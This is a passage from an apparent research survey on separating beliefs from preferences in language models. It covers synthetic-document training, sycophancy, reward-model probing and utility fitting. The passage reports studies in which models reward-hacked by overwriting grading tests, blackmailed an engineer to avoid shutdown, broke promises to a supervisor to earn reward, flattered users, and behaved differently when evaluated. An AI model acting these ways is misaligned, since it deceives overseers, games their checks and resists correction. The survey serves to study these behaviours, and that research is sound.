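| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

These documents combined claims about what Claude wants (to maximise reward above all else), what it does (hack at every chance) and the most efficient way to get reward (hacking). Any of the three could therefore explain the rise in hacking.

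One clue is that the largest model also reasoned about reward more often after training on the "never hacks" documents. Those documents described a Claude that puts the user's intent first, but they added that doing so is the best way to maximise reward. The model seems to have picked up an interest in reward from this supporting detail, even though it hacked less. Imitating the Claude in the documents would not produce both changes, although the model may only have been repeating a topic it had read a lot about. A better test would train one model only on claims about Claude's conduct and another only on claims about what earns reward, but Hu and colleagues did not divide their documents this way.

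Ordinary assistant training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and left at most small increases in milder hacking. But some of the influence may have remained undetected. In a further experiment, models were first trained to be helpful assistants, and they then reasoned very little about reward. Hu and colleagues next trained them on tasks that rewarded hacking, and the models previously trained on the "always hacks" documents began to reason about reward much more often than the others.

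Training on documents about the world may change a model's behavior less than training on documents about the model itself. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment shifted on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones. They also behaved no differently on later tasks, unlike the models trained on political conversations. This doesn't show that their preferences were unaffected, because they may not have recalled the new facts during the tasks, or may have had no preferences to which those facts were relevant.

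### Teaching a model its principles

Anthropic has since used such documents to improve Claude's behavior. In tests on fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Neither the stories nor the documents targeted blackmail, but training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

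Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this account, the stories changed how the model expected AIs to behave and the model imitated that behavior, so its preferences about blackmail need not have changed.

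Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. The average misconduct rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. They then matched that 1% with a much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The AI in those conversations faced no dilemma of its own, so the model had no refusals to copy.

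The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate was 19%. The model evidently learned something general from the reasons in the answers. It may have come to care more about honesty and legitimate oversight, which would be a new preference, or it may already have wanted to act well and learned what that requires.

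To choose between these, researchers could train the model on documents stating that Anthropic now approves of blackmail in such cases. A model that wanted only to meet Anthropic's standards would go back to blackmail, while one that objected to blackmail itself would not. Kutasov and colleagues did not try this, but they did write separate sets of documents about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, how Claude tends to behave and what Claude prefers. This is close to the division that Hu and colleagues' experiment lacked. However, they used the sets to compare documents with chat transcripts, and found that documents taught the constitution's content better.

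They also found that a model can learn what Claude values without fully adopting those values. After the training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Still, the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to do better on the blackmail test, so the knowledge had some effect on behavior.

Evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues reported survived reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar documents often disappeared with further training and did not extend to more realistic tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports larger changes in misconduct when developers introduced documents about AI behaviour later in training.

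### Changing what earns reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating a belief. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. Their documents described what graders and other authorities favour, but never how AI models respond, so a model had no behaviour to imitate.

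Their early attempts, which changed beliefs about one authority at a time, failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it then read documents stating that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law and started using comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Belief transfer would also make an ordinary helpful model look like a reward-seeker, since it might reasonably infer that users want whatever graders reward.

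They therefore set the authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants a feature f and that another authority, D, wants its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy produces f, the measure is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where G is the grader. A positive number means that the model tends to side with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. If it had learned instead that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership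 wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. In one transcript, the late copy recalled that the leadership regards broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke the promise.

If the documents had created the preference for pleasing the grader, they should have affected both copies about equally. But the gap was 78 points in the late copy and 16 in the early one, which suggests that the reinforcement learning had already strengthened this preference and the documents only redirected it. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the late copy was better at absorbing documents, and found none adequate. On coding tasks, the gap also changed little over the run when the conflict was between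 two authorities other than the grader.

As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise much less often than it had before training on either, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies cancels any effect the sets share, but that effect remains in the models. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after training, so other preferences may have changed too. The method also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

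### A stable goal with an editable belief

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used documents to instil beliefs in language models about what reward models prefer. The language models then generalised to act on those beliefs. This kind of hidden objective is most informative when training rewards the model for acting on only some of the beliefs.

Suppose the model learns from the documents that reward models favor rhymes in weather reports and lists of five in travel advice, and is then rewarded only for the rhymes. If it starts giving travel advice in lists of five, the reward can't have taught it that directly, and a habit of rhyming wouldn't produce lists. The simplest explanation is that the model has acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and combines it with what it has learned about them. An editor could then change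 the model's behavior by changing its belief about lists. Removing the goal would take a separate edit, and training away only the rhymes might leave it in place.

If the documents also portray AI models as exploiting these preferences, the model may still be imitating that portrayal. Kutasov and colleagues rely on a similar effect, expecting that once documents have described Claude's whole character, training on some of its traits will bring out the rest. Telling the finished model that reward models now dislike lists of five would settle the question. If it stopped writing them, its behavior would depend on the goal and the belief together.

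Højmark and colleagues found much the same in models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach them what each authority wanted in code. On short Python tasks, each version wrote in the style its own authority wanted, and switched style when the documents reversed that authority's wishes. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader's wishes. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. With that exception, the models behaved as though they had a stable goal and a belief that researchers could edit separately.

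### Training on tastes and attitudes

Effects in the other direction, from preferences to beliefs, are harder to measure, because training that changes what a model wants can change its answers without changing its beliefs. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on small sets of harmless-looking answers. One set had 100 answers that favoured country music and didn't mention political parties or policies. A judging model then rated the extremity of answers to prompts that probed for hard-right views, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model's answers scored 0.09, and the retrained model's scored 0.65.

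Some of the changes concerned matters of fact. Another training set gave accurate advice on food safety in the style of a wellness magazine. After training on it, the model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user said that a 5G tower was causing their intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the retrained one offered sympathy. The retrained model had learned no false facts about food or phone masts. It might have become more credulous or less willing to contradict people.

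Graham and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so they can't tell whether the training changed beliefs or preferences. Applying a truth probe to the same claims before and after training would help. The training may also have changed neither. Models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose right over left when asked about physical directions, and those trained on left-leaning economics became less likely to. Political convictions don't explain a choice between physical directions, so at least part of the shift probably came from associations between words.

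Training on attitudes can also change what a model appears to believe about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as a person who feels incapable would. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on a few hundred of these reactions were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" as models trained on a capable person's reactions. When the researchers presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as examples on a therapy worksheet, at least half of the shift on a questionnaire about self-beliefs remained, so simple copying doesn't explain the change well.

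The models had not forgotten the answers, but they might have lost confidence in them (a change in belief) or become less willing to risk an error (a change in preference). Comparing the probability a model assigns to the right answer with how often it gives that answer would help separate the two.

### Is sycophancy a changed belief?

The same problem arises with the most common kind of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of which answers are better, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model could already give. Sycophancy can increase in this way without any change in what the model believes.

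In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in a simulated shop, where a model advised customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The model had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The table shows results for Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded it for satisfying users.

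| What the model had been told | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to each option. After RLHF, the model more often asserted that a product had the feature even when this estimate was low. They conclude that it had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. But multiple-choice answers are also model output, and RLHF might have taught the model to flatter customers in conversation without changing how it answers such questions. Supporting evidence from the model's activations would make the estimate more convincing.

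*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, the individual units that make up a model's attention, in twelve open-weight models. It ranked the heads by how strongly they responded to a user's mistaken opinion, and separately by how strongly they responded to false statements with no user involved. In the typical model, two thirds of the top heads were on both lists. This suggests that a model registers a user's error in much the same way as any other falsehood.

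Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). Since the model could still judge facts without these heads, they can't be the only place where it represents the truth. They seem to link detecting an error to objecting to it.

The same paper comes close to directly testing whether changing a preference changes beliefs. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy using pairs of better and worse answers. Sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other. Probes that read correctness from the activations scored within 0.05 of their earlier results, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the models still distinguished truth from falsehood, but not that their credences were unchanged, because the score depends only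 on whether the probe ranks true claims above false ones. If training had made a model equally more doubtful of every claim, the score would have been the same.

Some sycophancy may still involve a real change of mind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that a user's opinion is evidence, and that a sycophantic model gives it too much weight. The paper also suggests that "sycophancy" covers several different things. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained probes to detect agreement with false claims and tested them on agreement with opinions, and the reverse. The probes lost only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same scale in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of agreement may therefore be much alike in Gemma, where a wish to please would explain both, and more distinct in Llama.

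*BASIL* (2025) describes a comparison that could separate a model being persuaded by the user from it wanting to please them. The model estimates how likely something is when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party has, and when the user has. If the third party and the user are equally well informed, their opinions are equally good evidence, so a larger shift towards the user's opinion suggests a wish to agree. The model might still be reporting probabilities it doesn't hold. Reading its activations under all three conditions would show whether its internal estimate had changed along with its stated one.

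## What can probing reward models and value estimates tell us?

The reward model used in RLHF takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. If the model favours accurate answers, that number depends on beliefs as well as preferences, because the model has to judge which answers are accurate. Researchers who study preferences in such a model therefore still have to separate them from its beliefs.

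### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually start with a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains. They then train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x:

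$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.5, and if the first scores 2 points higher, it is 0.88. Scores of 7 and 5 therefore give the same probability as scores of 2 and 0, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model produces the gap. If people chose an answer because it was correct, the model can match their choice only by using what it has learned about the subject.

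Much of that knowledge and some of the values come from the original language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, and traced differences in which words they scored highly to the probabilities the original models gave those words. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

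### Reversing a score by changing a belief

Suppose a user asks how hot the oven should be for a cake, and two answers are identical except that one gives 350°F and the other 450°F. A reward model trained to favour accuracy might score each answer at 4 times its credence that the figure is right. With credences of 0.95 and 0.05, the scores are 3.8 and 0.2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 97% of the time.

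Suppose an editor swaps the two credences and changes nothing else. The scores swap too, and the model predicts that people will prefer 450°F 97% of the time, though it values accuracy as much as before. Changing the 4 to −4, which would make the model value inaccuracy, would have produced the same gap on this question. We can distinguish the two edits with a second question, on which the model has a credence of 0.9 in the right answer and 0.1 in the wrong one, because only the change to −4 would make it score the wrong answer higher.

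| | Credence in 350°F | Weight on accuracy | Score gap, 350°F minus 450°F | Score gap on the second question, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.95 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Belief edited | 0.05 | 4 | −3.6 | 3.2 |
| Preference edited | 0.95 | −4 | −3.6 | −3.2 |

Language models prompted to act as judges behave much like the model in this example. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges were told to mark answers against a reference answer in the prompt, but they often ignored the reference when it contradicted their own knowledge. When the researchers swapped in a reference that matched what the judge already believed, the judge marked almost as accurately as with the original reference. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, so their beliefs probably caused the failures. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly notes that a judge confident in its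 own wrong answer will penalise correct ones.

These studies varied the reference or compared questions, but did not change the judges' beliefs. A closer test would use synthetic documents to implant the 450°F claim in a reward model, then check whether its scores reversed on questions about cakes and stayed the same on everything else.

### When scores depart from beliefs

A reward model can also give a high score to a wrong answer even when it can identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the prompt suggested no answer. When a user's suggestion of a wrong answer was added to the prompt, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The models may have weighted agreement above accuracy, or the suggestion may have lowered their credence in the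 right answer. *BASIL*'s comparison of a user's opinion with a third party's would help distinguish these explanations.

Fein and colleagues also found that the models penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To remove this bias, they contrasted final-layer activations on hedged and direct answers, as one would to build a steering vector, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

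$$h_{\text{null}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Afterwards, each model tended to score direct wording higher when it could rank the plain answers correctly and hedged wording higher when it could not. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a broad set of tests for reward models, stayed at 70.1%. This looks like an edit mostly to preferences, since it removed a general bias against hedging and left the models' knowledge usable. But like the probe scores in Pandey's study, accuracy could miss changes in credence that don't alter how the answers are ranked.

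A related edit had mixed results. Fein and colleagues attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model was right. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Skywork reward model built on Qwen but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another built on Llama. In the second model, the directions apparently encoded both the model's confidence and a preference for confident wording. Removing half as much kept that model's correlation at 0.35. The researchers found no linear edit for sycophancy that reduced agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

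### Looking for the preference inside

The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, where h is the list of final activations, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. We can't assume that h represents the model's beliefs about the answer and w its preferences, because doubling one activation and halving its weight gives the same score, and h may already include an evaluation of the answer.

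*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied w to the activations after each layer to see when the gap between a better and a worse answer emerged. The gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers in a Skywork model, and between 64% and 78% of the way through in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives. This is consistent with a model that first represents what an answer says and then evaluates it, but the method follows only one direction, so it can't show what else the earlier layers compute.

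The components that contribute most to a reward model's score need not be the ones that change it most when patched. On one pair of answers, the last feedforward sublayer of the Skywork model contributed the most, at 5.6 points, but activation patching had its largest effect, about 30 points, at the first feedforward sublayer. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, based on only three pairs per model. The large effect in the first layer doesn't show that the preference is located there, because patching that layer changes the input to every later layer.

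The same caution applies to the names of directions. Nadaf extracted directions for several concepts and added each to the Skywork model's activations. The "confidence" direction raised the score by about 0.77 points per unit, and the "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. These concepts are near-opposites, so if each direction captured only the concept in its name, we would expect at least one to raise the score less. The two directions may share a more general quality that the model rewards.

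Sparse autoencoders offer a finer breakdown. They are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, so fᵢ looks like a description of the answer and w·dᵢ like the value placed on it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds this step into the reward model so that researchers can trace a score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for the features that differ most in activity between chosen and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. However, a feature that separates safe answers from unsafe ones could represent "this explains how to make a weapon", which would be a belief that leaves the valuation to w, or "this is a bad answer", which would already include a valuation.

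### Changing one thing about the input

Researchers can avoid some of these labels by changing the input and watching the score. This method goes back to *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which studied small networks trained to predict reward in simple games. In one game, an agent earned 1 point for covering a green goal block. The network predicted this reward well, but it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers deleted the block, the network output about 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second block, it output about 0 even though the agent had covered the first. These outputs fit a network that values reaching the goal but wrongly takes a missing block as proof that the agent got there, and they equally fit one that values the block's disappearance.

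In text, it is hard to change one trait and keep the facts the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery. If a rewrite leaves the claims intact, a higher score suggests that the reward model values the trait itself, unless it treats the trait as a sign of accuracy, as it might with jargon. Tests that change the facts by planting errors can make a reward model seem more knowledgeable than it is. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models have more trouble with errors that language models make naturally than with errors the language models were told to make.

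Engineers can also move some of the beliefs outside the reward model. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines ArmoRM's preference score with a separate check on factual correctness, which uses either a language model's knowledge or a web search. Changing the search results would change only the factual part of the score, and ArmoRM's own beliefs would still affect the rest.

### What an estimate of value combines

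A language model that is working through a task may also carry an estimate of how well it will do. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state s is the total reward an agent can expect from there:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s\big]$$

The r terms are the rewards that follow, discounted by γ as before. If there is only one prize and no discounting, V is the chance of winning it times its worth. An agent with a 0.5 chance at a prize worth 10 has a V of 5. If V rises to 8, the chance may have gone up to 0.8 or the worth to 16. A probe that reads V perfectly would output 8 in both cases.

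In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this quantity in models solving maths problems. They counted a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so V was the probability of getting the answer right. Before the model began its answer, a probe using fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer predicted success with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The length of the question alone scored 0.62.

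Setting the most important 1% of these "value neurons" to zero, one layer at a time, cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer hardly changed the model's recall of simple facts. The neurons matter for reasoning, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked out neurons that are simply very active. Since every correct answer was worth the same, the experiment measures expected success and can't show whether the model likes some successes more than others.

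### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game to find a more general signal in Qwen3-8B. In 300 scripted conversations, a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation before the dash from its average activation after it. The resulting direction also separated "before" from "after" for rules they had not used to construct it, scoring above 0.95 on the same scale.

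On hard maths problems, the axis was higher when the model said its answer was right, and it dropped when the model stopped to correct itself. Steering towards high value made the model persist with its approach, and steering towards low value made it backtrack. These results suggest that the axis tracks expected success, but training a preference also changed it. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from lists. The axis was highest on that word in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards.

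The value axis barely rose when the word appeared among the options in the user's message, going from 19.3% to 20.2% in the ten copies tested. It should have risen there too if it measured how much the model liked the word. Adding the axis to an option in the message didn't make the model choose that option more often either. A second direction, the "boundary axis", contrasted the paragraph written after the first +1 with the one before it. This axis did rise when the word appeared among the options, and steering an option along it raised the rate at which the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, while the boundary axis tracks how good something is. But they take "good" to mean likely to earn the user's approval, which is also partly a forecast.

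The same ambiguity appears in a model that researchers trained to act differently when evaluated. The model had also learned from synthetic documents that a fictional company, Wood Labs, evaluates AI models. Its activations along the value axis were about 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts mentioning Wood Labs than for prompts suggesting ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that it may find it easier to tell what counts as success in an evaluation.

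### A reward with no prior meaning

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to isolate reward by training language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. A ruler earned reward and a card index brought punishment. The researchers compared activations on moves that led to each, which gave a direction from punishment to reward. Steering towards punishment made models backtrack, refuse and express less confidence, even if they had never seen the maze. The effects also appeared when the emoji were swapped. On maths and general knowledge questions, activations were closer to the reward end for correct answers, including among answers given with similar confidence.

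They call this a "functional welfare axis", an estimate of how well things are going for the system's goals, so it seems closer to success than to liking. In an informal check, Han did not find that the trained model liked the ruler outside the maze. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that such a state could be a preference, a judgement of value, or a belief that a desire has been satisfied. A person can get what they wanted, know it, and feel little pleasure, so even a signal that tracks success perfectly may not measure liking.

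### Separating chance from worth

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary the chance of success and the value of success independently. They could first find out what the model prefers by offering it choices between guaranteed outcomes, perhaps also using a preference vector derived from its choices of task. They could then tell it that a random draw will decide whether it gets an outcome, and state the odds.

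| What the signal measures | Chance 0.2, worth 10 | Chance 0.8, worth 10 | Chance 0.2, worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Worth of the outcome | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected reward, V | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The draw matters because a model might try harder for a better prize, which would make its chance of success rise with the prize's worth. Steering could test the same distinction causally. If a direction changes only the forecast, steering along it should make the model accept gambles with a lower chance of winning, without changing which of two certain outcomes it picks.

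The maze allows a similar test. Once a model had learned to reach the ruler, researchers could tell it either that rulers no longer earn anything or that its moves now often fail. A valuation of rulers should fall only in the first case, and an estimate of the chance of reaching one only in the second. If the signal changed only after many more runs through the maze, it would probably be a cached value, with no separate forecast or valuation to edit.

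## Is there an internal representation of what a model prefers?

To train a probe that reads a model's preferences, researchers need a measure of those preferences. One approach is to offer the model many pairs of options, find the utilities that best explain its choices, and train the probe to predict those utilities from its activations.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to answer "A" or "B". Some models always answer "A", or always "B", when they have no preference between two outcomes, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly in both orders and averaged the answers, which turns that habit into an even split.

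They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

$$\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the decline in poverty has a mean of 2, the kayak has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the decline in poverty about 98% of the time. Fitting means searching for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most likely.

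The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from activations more accurately in larger models.

A good fit doesn't show that the numbers measure preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted the same kind of score to models' answers about which of two US cities has more people, and those scores summarise beliefs about population. Chawla and colleagues also found that no single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies in their seven open-weight models. When one model had to say who should die in a car accident, it picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old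 woman, but the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better. If a model uses several rankings, an edit could change its average choices by making it use one ranking more often, without altering any of the rankings.

A model's beliefs affect the utility it assigns to any outcome whose description leaves details unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of their utilities for particular candidates, weighted by each candidate's chances. Convincing a model that a Democratic winner is more likely to be its favourite candidate would therefore raise the utility it assigns to a Democratic victory without changing its preferences between the candidates.

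One remedy is to measure beliefs separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, and separately ask it to diagnose the patient or defer the decision. They then estimate how heavily the model weighs each kind of error. Without the option to defer, a model that diagnosed the disease whenever it put the probability above 0.2 would be treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm.

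Yamin and colleagues also propose a test for cross-effects. They put the correct probability for each patient in the prompt and estimate the costs again. If the prompt changed only beliefs, the old and new costs should predict the same improvement in the model's decisions. The method depends on the model reporting the probabilities it actually uses.

### Rewriting a model's utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They had a language model simulate six citizens for each question, with profiles from US census data, and recorded their votes on 12,746 pairs of outcomes. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80% of the pairs. If four of the six citizens chose A, training pushed the model towards answering "A" two thirds of the time. A second term in the training objective penalised changes to the model's activations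 on ordinary instructions.

On the remaining pairs, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it picked the option with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The training and test pairs used the same 373 outcomes, so the model may have learned how the citizens ranked those outcomes without adopting their values. But its political bias also fell, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that the change generalised.

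Even if it did, the training may have changed beliefs as well as preferences. A model could rank a carbon tax higher because it gives more weight to protecting the climate, or because it now predicts that the tax will cut emissions more. Either change would raise its agreement with the assembly.

### Do these preferences affect anything else?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, since the models only said which outcome they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models to work harder. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the offer then compared work the same model had produced under different prompts.

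| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well, against no such plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds a harmful cause, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work. Urging the models to do better did help, so they had room to improve. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work got worse when the cause was harmful, so the offers had some effect. An edit could therefore change a model's stated preferences while having little effect on the rest of its behaviour.

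### A vector for preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used choices that the model acts on. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, maths problems and requests for harmful help. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations x at the end of the user's message:

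$$\hat\mu = w\cdot x+b$$

The weights w form a direction in activation space called the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 is perfect. On a topic excluded entirely from training, the correlations were still about 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe might predict the utilities well by recognising the kinds of task that a model tends to choose. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. That probe predicted the utilities less accurately, especially on new topics.

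They also changed the models' tastes while keeping the tasks the same. When they added an instruction such as "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks on that subject correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. In a subtler test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. The probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

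A more drastic test used an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds helpful tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics and supplied a response that fulfilled each request. The table shows, for Gemma, the average score for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones.

| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
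| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

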